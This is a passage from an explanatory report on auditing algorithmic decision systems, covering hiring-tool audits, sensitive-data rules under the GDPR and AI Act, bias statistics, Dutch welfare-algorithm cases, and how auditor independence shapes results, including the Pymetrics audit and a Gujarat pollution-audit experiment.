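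During 2025 the regulator then contacted 37 employers that it thought were likely to use automated hiring tools. Most thought it unlikely that they were making solely automated decisions, but the regulator concluded that 16 probably were, according to the ICO's *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment?* The ICO's *How are employers automating their recruitment processes* explains that the employers hadn't put the legal safeguards in place because they hadn't recognised the decisions as automated. All 16 agreed to act on the regulator's recommendations. This second exercise relied on information that employers volunteered, and the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* describes it as "not an audit or investigation". The figure of 16 out of 37 can't be generalised to all employers, because the regulator chose ones it already suspected.

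UK law has moved away from the EU's. Since 5 February 2026, organisations may make solely automated decisions on almost any legal basis if they apply safeguards, including a way to challenge the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) calls on employers to test regularly for bias and suggests they consider monthly reviews. Employers can't test well for bias without knowing applicants' characteristics.

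### Sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. These categories cover data that reveal a person's race, ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. They also cover data about health, genes, sex life and sexual orientation, and biometric data such as fingerprints when used to identify people. Sex and age are not on the list, so an auditor can compare men with women under the ordinary rules. Using data about ethnicity or religion, or most information about disability, requires an exception, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

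The prohibition has a purpose, because data that can reveal discrimination can also be used to discriminate. One company covered by the UK audits inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names and profiles. It let recruiters filter candidates by these inferences and did not use them to look for bias.

The EU's AI Act made the conflict harder to ignore. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) explains that the act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools, to examine their datasets for bias. Article 10(5) therefore let these developers process special categories of personal data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias.

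That exception did not cover deployers. The software company could have relied on it to test its formula using applicants' ethnicity, but the hospital could not have relied on it to test its cut-off, even if the cut-off caused the disparity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a. The new article also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and both developers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For these added groups, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article permits them to test but expressly does not require it.

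An organisation may use the data only if nothing else, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work. It must pseudonymise the data (replace names and other direct identifiers with codes), limit reuse, control and document access, and record why it needed the data. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies asked legislators to keep the requirement that such processing be strictly necessary, The National Law Review reported. The final agreement reinstated that standard, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before legislators in July 2026, as Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted.

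Two of the conditions complicate independent audits. No "other parties" may receive or access the data, and it is unclear whether an auditor hired by the developer counts as one. If so, the developer would have to run the tests itself and the auditor could only check its work, which would leave the developer in control of the most important evidence. The developer must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so a later auditor may be unable to repeat the original test. Keeping the code and the group totals would help, provided the totals don't identify anyone.

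### Ways round the conflict

The simplest solution is to ask candidates for the data. One company audited in the UK sent candidates an optional survey after its game-based assessment and used the answers to check that its training data were representative. The regulator recommends optional surveys, but people who answer may differ from people who don't.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and the employer selects 400 from group A and 300 from group B. The impact ratio is 0.75. The employer sends out the survey with the results, and 60% of successful applicants reply but only 20% of rejected ones. Among those who reply, the selection rate is 240 out of 360 (67%) for group A and 180 out of 320 (56%) for group B, so their impact ratio is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. An auditor could spot the problem because the employer selected 35% of all applicants but 62% of those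 who replied. Surveying applicants before anyone knows the outcome would avoid this distortion.

Alternatively, someone else can hold the sensitive data, as the national statistics office did for the audit of the Dutch student grant checks. This works only where official records contain the characteristic, and few countries keep a register of religion or disability. A trusted third party could instead collect the answers from applicants, match them to the hospital's decisions using codes, and return only the selection rates. The third party would probably need applicants' explicit consent, since Article 4a doesn't let a developer or deployer pass sensitive data to others.

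Many companies infer the characteristic, often from a name, instead of asking for it. The ICO found that this worked only for gender, age and ethnicity, and only in broad categories such as "Asian". It concluded that inferred data are not accurate enough to monitor bias and so do not comply with UK law. The restrictions on sensitive data also still apply, because a deliberate guess about someone's ethnicity is special category data. In the United States, Relman Colfax also had to rely on estimates of race in its work on Upstart.

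Random errors in a proxy tend to hide a gap. Take the same 2,000 applicants, with true selection rates of 40% and 30%, and a proxy that puts 20% of each group in the wrong one:

measured rate for A = 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 30% = 38%

measured rate for B = 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 40% = 32%

The measured impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 32 ÷ 38, or 0.84, so the employer passes the four-fifths rule because of the proxy's mistakes. The distortion is worse when the minority is small. If group A has 9,000 applicants and group B has 1,000, the same proxy labels 2,600 people as B, 1,800 of whom belong to A, and the measured ratio is 0.93.

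An auditor who knows the error rate, e, can correct the measured gap. With groups of equal size, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e, so the true gap here is 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 percentage points. If the auditor knows only that the error rate is between 15% and 25%, the corrected ratio is between 0.78 and 0.71, and the employer still fails. But estimating the error rate requires the true characteristics of at least some applicants, and the correction assumes that the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to selection. If recruiters react to names, members of group B whose names sound like group A's may get more interviews. A name-based proxy would count those people as group A and could exaggerate the gap.

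Differential privacy protects individuals by adding random noise to published figures. For any person and any possible result, it guarantees that

probability of the result with her data ≤ e^ε × probability of the result without her data

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not the error rate, and ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.5, including her data can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely, so readers learn little about her. A common method adds noise to each count, with a typical size of √2 ÷ ε, or about 2.8 people. For the 400 and 300 people selected above, an error of three in each count would move the impact ratio by about 0.01. At the village clinic, which selected 6 of 20 women, the error in that count would be three or more about a fifth of the time. An error of three would turn the 6 into a 3 or a 9, changing the ratio from 0.75 to 0.38 or 1.13.

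Even when the published figures contain noise, somebody must still hold the true data. An older technique, randomised response, avoids this by adding the noise before the data leave the applicant. A program on her own phone could reverse her answer with 20% probability, so that nobody else knows whether the answer it sends is true. The auditor would again expect to measure rates of 38% and 32%, but could recover the 40% and 30% because the error rate would be known exactly. However, detecting the smaller measured gap takes about 990 applicants per group instead of 350, which rules the method out for most small employers.

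### Privacy laws that require audits

The GDPR gives regulators the power to audit any controller, but has no general rule that controllers must hire an auditor. Some newer privacy laws do require audits, on different terms:

| Law | Who must arrange an audit | How often | Must the auditor be an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Personal Information Protection Law and 2025 audit measures | Every organisation that decides how to handle personal data | Regularly, and at least every two years if it holds data on more than 10 million people | Only if a regulator orders it |
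| India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 and 2025 rules | Large or high-risk data holders that the government designates | Every 12 months | The auditor must be "independent" |
| California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026 | Businesses whose data use poses a significant security risk | Yearly, once the duty begins | No |

China's measures took effect on 1 May 2025. An organisation can normally audit itself, but a regulator can order it to hire a professional firm if its practices pose serious risks or may harm many people, or after a serious incident, such as a leak of data on more than a million people. No firm may audit the same organisation more than three times in a row. The audits cover automated decisions, including whether a company uses them to charge people unreasonably different prices.

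India comes closest to requiring an outside auditor for every organisation it designates. Its data protection act calls for an "independent" auditor without defining the term, but an employee of the company probably wouldn't qualify. Under the rules as issued in November 2025, the audit duty begins in May 2027. The auditor evaluates compliance with the act, and the company must check that its algorithms are unlikely to endanger people's rights.

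In California, an employee may do a business's cybersecurity audit if they are objective and don't report to the managers who run its cybersecurity. The first audit reports are due in April 2028 from businesses with annual revenue above $100 million. The audits cover only cybersecurity, so a hiring tool could pass while rejecting applicants unfairly. A business that uses automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring, must also assess the risks to people's privacy, but it writes that assessment itself.

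## Can an audit check compliance with human rights?

Equal treatment and privacy are human rights, so an auditor who tests for discrimination or checks how a company uses personal data already covers part of human rights compliance. Human rights law also protects social security, a fair hearing and the means to challenge an official decision. It can also require a government to show that it needs a system, which few technical tests address.

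### What states and companies owe

States are legally bound to respect human rights, which means not violating them, and to protect them, which means stopping others from violating them. A town that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits because of an AI system's score may breach the first obligation, and a government that lets employers use discriminatory software may breach the second. In most of Europe, people can bring such complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, first in national courts and then in the European Court of Human Rights.

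For companies, the main international standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. They should look for harm they cause or contribute to, act on what they find, track the results and report them. They should draw on internal or independent outside expertise for this, so a developer can assess itself. The principles aren't a treaty, and nobody can sue under them, but national law makes some of this binding, for instance by banning discrimination in hiring. Where no such law applies, an auditor can report that a company broke its promise to follow the principles, but usually not that it acted illegally.

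### A treaty that is not yet in force

In September 2024 the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature. Countries that join must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. They must also address the risks from other companies, but can choose how. They do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence.

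The convention requires members to identify and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, and where appropriate to require testing before first use. Members must also consider whether to ban some uses. No article requires an outside auditor to examine any particular system, but Article 26 requires each member to have at least one independent oversight body with adequate powers, expertise and resources. That body could carry out audits, but the convention leaves this to each country.

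The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe countries. According to a Dutch government database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it had 21 signatories by late October 2026, but only the EU, which doesn't count as one of the three countries, had ratified it. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through its own AI Act, so the act matters more than the convention to a European hospital or software company.

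### HUDERIA and Article 27

The Council of Europe also publishes a voluntary assessment method, the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), which has four parts. The team building or using a system first looks for risks in its purpose, design and setting. The team then consults people the system may affect, assesses the possible harms in more detail, and plans how to prevent or repair them.

HUDERIA rates each harm by how serious it is, how many people it affects and for how long, how reversible it is, and how likely it is. A team can choose how to combine these ratings, but multiplying them could make a grave harm to ten people rank below a minor harm to thousands. HUDERIA therefore suggests giving weight to grave harms that affect few people.

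Early on, the team also answers what HUDERIA calls "zero questions", such as whether existing methods would solve the problem better than AI. It may conclude that nobody should build the system. But the project team usually answers these questions itself, and a team with a budget and a deadline has reasons to favor building the system. HUDERIA suggests that teams consider bringing in outside experts, and even lets them decide whether to consult affected people.

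Article 27 of the AI Act will require some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The requirement covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital would have to do an assessment before using a tool to rank job applicants, but a supermarket using the same tool would not.

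The hospital must describe how and how often it will use the tool, whom it may affect, the risks of harm to them, how people will oversee it, and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It must send the results to the authority that supervises AI products. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database. None of this requires an outside auditor, and the hospital doesn't have to say whether it needs the tool. The GDPR's data protection impact assessment does cover necessity, but only for the use of personal data.

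The 2026 amendments (Council of the EU, 2026) let deployers refer to their data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, where it already meets an obligation under Article 27. They also require the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, accepts that reusing this work could avoid duplication but warns that deployers may skip the wider assessment. It argues that most organisations concentrate on data security in their data protection assessments, while some harms don't come from personal data at all. If a town closes its benefits office because software now handles claims, people who can't use a computer lose access even if the town protects their data well.

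Article 27 will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt from the high-risk rules unless someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Turning a right into audit questions

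"Does the system respect the right to an effective remedy?" is too vague to audit. The Framework Convention makes it more specific by requiring that people get enough information to contest a decision and have an effective way to complain. For a town that uses a score to investigate people on benefits, an auditor could ask:

- Does the letter announcing an investigation mention the score and the information behind it?
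- Does the town keep paying benefits until the investigation ends?
- How long do complaints take, and how many succeed?
- Can the official who handles a complaint overrule the score, and how often does that happen?

The auditor can answer all of these questions from letters, payment records and complaint files. If the law doesn't specify how long a complaint can take, somebody has to set a limit before the auditor can pass or fail the town on it.

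Other rights, such as respect for private life, allow interference if it has a basis in law and is proportionate. (A few, such as the right not to be tortured, allow none.) Courts word the proportionality test differently, but it usually has four steps. The interference must have a legitimate aim, be suitable for achieving it, be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work as well, and strike a fair balance between the benefit and the harm.

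### A welfare-fraud score, step by step

In this invented example, a town pays benefits to 10,000 people, and 400 of them receive more than they should. The town uses a score based on 15 pieces of personal information to choose 500 people a year for a home visit. An auditor compares it with three alternatives:

| Method | Home visits | Overpayments found | Visits that found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
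| Random selection | 500 | 20 | 480 |
| The town's score | 500 | 60 | 440 |
| A simpler score using 4 pieces of information | 500 | 55 | 445 |
| A letter asking everyone to check their details | 0 | 70 | 0 |

Protecting public money will almost always qualify as a legitimate aim. The auditor looks for a written statement of the aim and checks that the town doesn't also use the scores for something else, such as deciding which tenants to evict.

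**Suitability.** Inspectors find three times as many overpayments when the town selects households by score as when it selects them at random, so the score helps. The comparison is fair only if the inspectors don't know how the town chose each household, because they might search harder when they expect to find something.

**Necessity.** The letter finds more overpayments than the score and involves no visits. If the town wants to pay people the right amount, it would struggle to justify the score. But if it wants to catch deliberate fraud, the letter may be useless, since someone who lied on the original form can lie again. The auditor can find out how many of the 60 overpayments were deliberate. The town council has to state which aim it is pursuing, and should have done so before buying the software.

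The simpler score uses far less personal information but misses five cases that the full score finds. Whether it works "as well" depends on how much effectiveness the town must give up to protect privacy. Upstart and its monitor disagreed over a similar question, how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model.

**Balance.** If the average overpayment is €1,500 and a visit costs €150, the town spends €75,000 on visits and recovers €90,000. It gains €15,000, and inspectors enter 440 homes where nothing is wrong. An auditor can establish these figures, and whether the 440 visits fall mainly on one group, but can't calculate how many euros justify an unwarranted search of someone's home. A court can rule that the intrusion goes too far, and the council can abandon the score even if a court would have allowed it. An auditor who writes "proportionate" is giving an opinion on whether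 the gain justifies the intrusion, and should keep that opinion separate from the measurements.

### SyRI

The Netherlands has tested several of these questions on real systems. One was SyRI ("system risk indication"), a government system for detecting benefit, tax and labour fraud. The law let public bodies combine 17 categories of data, including people's work, debts, education, housing and health insurance, and run a risk model on them. The authorities used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two individuals sued the state.

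In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to respect for private life. The judges accepted the aim of fighting fraud but objected that the state had not disclosed the model or its risk indicators. The state argued that people could use the information to avoid detection. Without it, neither the court nor the people SyRI scored could check how the system worked. The judges saw a danger that it would discriminate against people with low incomes or a migration background, but could not tell whether it did. They concluded that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. The government did not appeal.

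The claimants won even though no auditor had measured SyRI's errors. The system's secrecy helped decide the case. A confidential audit could have shown the court whether the model discriminated, but the people SyRI flagged would still not have known why. The ruling left room for governments to score people for fraud with a more transparent system and better safeguards.

### The childcare benefits scandal

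From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. It chose applications to check with the help of a risk model, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2021 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

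An auditor with the list of inputs could have spotted the nationality indicator in an afternoon. But the financial ruin came from how the tax authority applied the law. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, it usually reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. If the model had selected every nationality at the same rate, the penalty would have been spread more evenly but would have been just as large.

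An audit limited to the risk model would therefore have missed much of the injustice. Exposing the injustice did not bring a quick remedy either. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families whose benefits the authority had stopped, but the government resigned over the affair only in January 2021, after further work by parents, their lawyers, journalists and members of parliament.

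### The Court of Audit's nine algorithms

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the public body that checks government spending and performance, examined nine algorithms, from simple rules to machine learning, that government organisations were using. Its auditors had legal powers to obtain information. They applied criteria that the Court had published the year before, covering governance, the model and its data, privacy, computer security and ethics.

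Six of the nine algorithms failed to meet all the basic requirements. The police had not checked for bias in a system that predicted where burglaries were likely. The agency responsible for identity documents could not independently verify whether its algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly. Because the Court chose which algorithms to audit, the failure rate across the government may not be two thirds. But the audit is good evidence that serious organisations were running algorithms without basic controls two years after the SyRI ruling.

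These audits mainly covered how the organisations managed their algorithms. The police could fix their failing by testing for bias, which would bring them closer to passing. But a pass would not have settled whether they should send more officers to a neighbourhood because a computer predicts burglaries there, which is a policy choice.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid the earlier mistakes. Its Smart Check model was meant to flag welfare applications for further investigation, so that the city could investigate fewer people and find more errors. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* examined the project in 2025. The city had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, age and nationality.

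The first version still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. After the developers gave some past cases more weight in the training data, the gap nearly disappeared in tests. The city then tried the model on real applications for three months in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also recommended more investigations than caseworkers did, and was barely better at finding the applications that needed investigating. The city dropped the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000.

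Smart Check is the clearest evidence among these cases that fairness tests before launch aren't enough, because the model looked acceptable on old data but failed on new applicants. The pilot worked as a check because the city had stated its goals and compared the model with its existing method. However, the city was mostly checking its own work, with paid outside advice. Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, and their choices need the same tests.

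### Does an audit legitimise the system?

Critics object that auditors usually assess how well a system works without asking whether anyone should use it, so passing an audit can make an unacceptable project look respectable. Keyes, Hutson and Durbin made this point in *A Mulching Proposal* (2019), a satire about a company whose algorithm selects elderly people to be ground into food. The paper recommends ways to make the algorithm fairer, more accountable and more transparent, but none of them would stop the company from killing people.

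Real audits can have a milder version of this effect. An auditor who finds that a welfare score flags too many migrants invites the town to adjust the score. Debate then moves from whether the town should be searching poor people's homes for the sake of €15,000 to error rates, where the town has data and consultants.

The usual reply is that an audit can also assess necessity. Auditors can compare a system with doing nothing, with random checks or with a clearer form, and report that the town doesn't need it. HUDERIA's zero questions and the GDPR's necessity test already offer some precedent for this. The Dutch cases only partly support the reply.

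Smart Check is the best evidence that an audit can check compliance with human rights, because the comparison with caseworkers gave the city a reason to stop. But the city stopped because the model performed badly. If the model had found more errors with fewer investigations, there would have been a statistical case for using it, and the objection to scoring welfare applicants at all would have remained. An independent check of whether SyRI was necessary might have exposed the problem earlier, if the auditors had seen the model and could publish their findings. In the childcare affair, an audit would have needed to cover what happened to parents after selection. Even then, the response to the ombudsman suggests that officials might have ignored the result. The Court of Audit had the access and independence that a necessity review needs, but it mostly examined how organisations controlled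 systems they had already chosen.

Refusing to audit can also protect a bad system. DUO's risk profile for student grants ran for years before auditors measured the disparities it helped to cause. The objection is strongest before anyone has adopted a system, when a favourable audit might persuade a hesitant council to go ahead. Once a system is in use, an audit that measures its harm can give its opponents evidence. In either case, the auditor should report separately on whether the system is necessary, so that a good accuracy score can't make up for a failure to show any need.

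### What affected people add

Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, which advises the city on welfare and includes people who receive benefits. The council's members opposed Smart Check, but the city went ahead with the pilot. While the developers were working on how to screen applicants fairly, the members questioned why the city was treating applicants as potential fraudsters at all.

People who live with a system can also change what an auditor measures. In the invented town, officials might assume that the home visit is the main harm and count visits. Recipients might say the worst part is losing their income during the investigation. The auditor would then count days without payment, and might find that the 440 people with nothing wrong went an average of three weeks without payment. The town could remove much of that harm by paying benefits until it reached a decision, without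 changing the score. Recipients might also know that many overpayments start with a confusing question on the form. Fixing that question could be a cheaper remedy than either score.

Such knowledge is most useful before the auditor settles the criteria. The Framework Convention calls for considering affected people's views only "where appropriate". *Proposing PaFRIA*, which sets out a participatory version of the Article 27 assessment, finds that the AI Act merely suggests involving stakeholders, and does so in its explanatory text. A town can therefore consult people after it has bought the software, or choose a few who are likely to agree. Those with the most to lose may also stay away because they depend on the office consulting them. Consultation also can't replace the legal test, since one claimant's approval of a score doesn't waive another's right to privacy.

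## Who may audit, and what makes an auditor independent?

The invented town could ask an accountancy firm, a university or a public audit office to examine its welfare score. Each would bring different skills and see different records, and some would need the town's permission to publish what they found. The main candidates compare roughly as follows:

| Auditor | Main skill | Access | Usual source of money | Freedom to publish |
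|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountancy firm | Tracing decisions through records and controls | By contract | The auditee | Depends on the contract |
| Specialist AI audit company | Testing algorithms | By contract | The auditee | Depends on the contract |
| Certification body | Checking an organisation against a standard | By contract | The auditee | Usually confirms the certificate but not the findings |
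| Academics | Designing new tests | From outside, or by agreement | Universities and grants | High, unless an agreement limits it |
| Journalists and civil society | Finding affected people and hidden documents | Mostly from outside | Readers and donors | High, but with a risk of lawsuits |
| Regulator | Applying the law | Legal powers | Taxpayers or industry fees | Limited by confidentiality rules |
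| Public audit office | Judging how government spends and performs | Legal powers over public bodies | Taxpayers | High |

Accountancy firms are used to tracing a decision through an organisation's files, but their grasp of AI is harder to judge. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a review by the UK's audit regulator, which found that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how their own automated tools affected audit quality. Specialist companies such as ORCAA, Eticas and BABL AI concentrate on algorithms, but Birhane and colleagues found little public information about their methods. A hospital choosing between them therefore can't easily tell which is the most thorough.

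Academics can spend a year designing a test that no client ordered, and reporters can find rejected applicants whom a company would never have put forward. Both usually have to work without the company's records. The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the technology industry, objects that audits put the main burden of holding companies accountable on those with the fewest resources. A small charity that suspects discrimination has to pay for its own tests and possibly its own lawyers.

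Public bodies come closest to combining access with financial independence from the auditee. The Netherlands Court of Audit has both, but it audits government, so it can't examine a private employer's hiring tool. The UK's data protection regulator covers private companies, but it audited only the hiring-tool companies that consented.

### What independence consists of

An auditor may depend on the auditee for money or a future job, or may have worked for it before. The auditee may also choose the auditor, set the scope, control the report or supply the evidence. An auditor can be free of some of these ties and not others.

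Suppose an audit firm charges the hypothetical hospital €40,000 and hopes to be hired again next year. The firm has a reason to be lenient even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Casper and colleagues point out that companies can shop around for favourable auditors. Changing who pays isn't enough on its own, because if a public fund paid the fee but the hospital still picked the firm, lenient firms would still get more work.

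*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the lead auditor hold no direct shares in the audited company, and that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. It also favours moving, before the industry grows much larger, to payment models that don't make auditors directly dependent on the companies they audit.

A firm that advised the hospital on its cut-off score would be checking its own advice if it audited the system, and an auditor who hopes for a job at the hospital may not want to embarrass it. Financial auditing has rules on both earlier work and later employment. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes similar ones, including limits on selling other services to auditees and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and auditees. Cooling-off periods have a drawback in a young field, because an engineer who has just left a developer may be one of the few people who know how to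 examine its models.

A company that controls an audit's scope and publication can mislead the public even if the auditor is honest. HireVue, which sells video interviews and other hiring assessments, commissioned an audit from ORCAA and, according to Birhane and colleagues, defined its scope. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* reports that ORCAA read the documentation for one assessment and talked to staff and outsiders, but did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models. According to the same paper, HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release and required readers of the report to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

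Finally, an auditor may rely on the auditee's own tools and records. If the hospital exports the log and the hospital's own software calculates the impact ratio, a mistake in either carries over into the audit, and rules about money or employment would not prevent this.

### The Pymetrics audit

In 2020 the hiring company Pymetrics paid Northeastern University to audit its screening tool. Applicants play twelve short games, and a model compares their results with those of the employer's best current staff. Pymetrics promised to release a model only if it passed the four-fifths rule for sex and race on a reference group of past players, typically more than 10,000.

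In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) describe the contract they signed with Pymetrics before starting their audit. They could publish their results, including unfavourable ones, and only the company's code, data and internal manuals stayed confidential. Pymetrics had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors discussed it publicly. It could review their documents, but they had the final say over the text. Pymetrics paid their university the full amount as a grant before seeing the findings. The auditors did not tell the company which tests they would run. They published the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report on a web page, *Algorithm Audits*.

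The auditors considered working for free and decided against it. They thought that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and much of the work would fall on graduate students.

The auditors found that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and did not use sex or race to make predictions. They tried and failed to get a biased model past the test by feeding in manipulated data about an employer's staff. But nothing in the software stopped a Pymetrics data scientist from releasing a model without testing it. The company relied instead on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.

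*Outsider Oversight* argues that Pymetrics compromised the audit's independence by helping frame its questions. The auditors had agreed not to challenge the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. They also left out the company's yearly checks on real applicants. The audit paper discloses these limits, so readers can take them into account.

A larger omission was that the audit didn't assess whether the games predict who will do a job well. The auditors were computer scientists and said they weren't qualified to judge this. The omission matters because a tool that picked applicants by lottery would probably pass the four-fifths rule too. In *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) argue that an audit of a hiring tool should bring out the assumptions that justify using it.

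The audit also depended on the company's evidence. Pymetrics drew the random sample of five recent projects itself and ran the computer the auditors worked on. The auditors assumed good faith, partly because they had watched an employee build and release a model with the same process. Brookings advises auditors not to make this assumption, although it considers the audit much more thorough than HireVue's. It suggests that the Northeastern team could afford to be thorough because academics have other sources of income. That is plausible, but two audits are too few to establish it.

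According to a blog post by Classet, the Stanford study of about four million job applications used Pymetrics data and found racial disparities large enough to draw legal scrutiny in roughly one role in ten. This account is second-hand, and Classet is a vendor with a commercial interest. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't contradict the 2020 audit, which checked how Pymetrics tested its models before release and did not follow real applicants afterwards.

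### The Gujarat experiment

The contract with Northeastern protected publication, but Pymetrics still chose and paid its auditor. The best evidence on what happens when companies can neither choose nor pay their auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. They hired and paid the auditors themselves. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports. But auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), while a proper audit cost roughly 20,000 to 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

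Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire this type of auditor. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
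- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent independent technical teams, unannounced, to repeat the measurements after a random 20% of audit visits.
- In the second year they paid accurate auditors more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many auditors seem to have aimed for a figure that would attract no attention. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a longer account of the experiment, reports that auditors put 73% of readings for soot and dust from boiler chimneys between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the technical teams measured the same pollutant, only 19% of readings fell in that range.

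The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report false compliance. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. This is good evidence that the old system's problem was its incentives, and that replacing dishonest auditors would not have been enough.

The plants' average pollution also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants improved most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so these plants had the most to lose from honest reports.

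In a second part of the experiment, the researchers arranged extra government inspections, raising the average from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers thought the threat of a penalty was still too remote. On these early figures, extra inspections had less effect than changing whom the auditors worked for.

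The reform cost about $580 a year per plant, which covered more careful audits and the re-checks. The researchers estimated the benefit of cleaner air and water at more than $7,000 per plant, but considered both estimates too uncertain to prove an overall gain.

### How far this carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, the central fund, the re-checks and the higher fees. They also warn that the findings may not apply to other sectors. *Outsider Oversight* nevertheless draws on the experiment to argue that companies should ideally not choose or directly pay their AI auditors.

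The conflict of interest is the same in both fields, and Gujarat shows the risk of relying on qualifications and the threat of losing a licence. The remedy is harder to transfer. A technical team can measure a chimney again within a couple of weeks and compare the result with a legal limit. A second auditor could likewise recalculate the hospital's impact ratio from its log. Re-checks would work less well for questions such as whether the hospital consulted enough patients, because two honest auditors might disagree.

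Random assignment also requires a law that makes audits compulsory, because a hospital that disliked the auditor it drew could cancel a voluntary audit. It also requires enough auditors with the right skills. More auditors volunteered for the Gujarat experiment than it could use, but a firm that is good at testing hiring tools may be useless for examining a medical model. A central fund seems the easiest part to copy. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding for outside evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

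### Grading independence

In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed that audit reports rate independence with three grades, each from 0 to 3, instead of treating it as a yes-or-no matter. The proposal is aimed at AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and at auditors who use such agents themselves.

An audit receives three grades, and the lowest is its overall grade. The first reflects who controls the auditor. An outside firm that the auditee hires and pays gets 2, while an auditor appointed by a regulator gets 3. The second reflects how many components the auditor's AI tools share with the system under audit, such as the underlying model or safety filters. The third reflects who could have altered the evidence unnoticed. Ordinary company logs get 1, and records that reveal any later change get 2.

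Suppose the hospital's tool runs on a language model. An outside audit firm (graded 2) examines the hospital's ordinary log (1) with an AI tool built on the same model and software (0). The overall grade is 0 because the audit tool will tend to miss the same errors as the hospital's tool, however honest the firm is.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it seems to. If n reviewers tend to miss the same faults, with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, they are worth about this many independent reviewers:

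n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine language models from seven families, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.44 between judges, since 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2. Those models were scoring text, though, and the judgments of models that audit might be more or less correlated.

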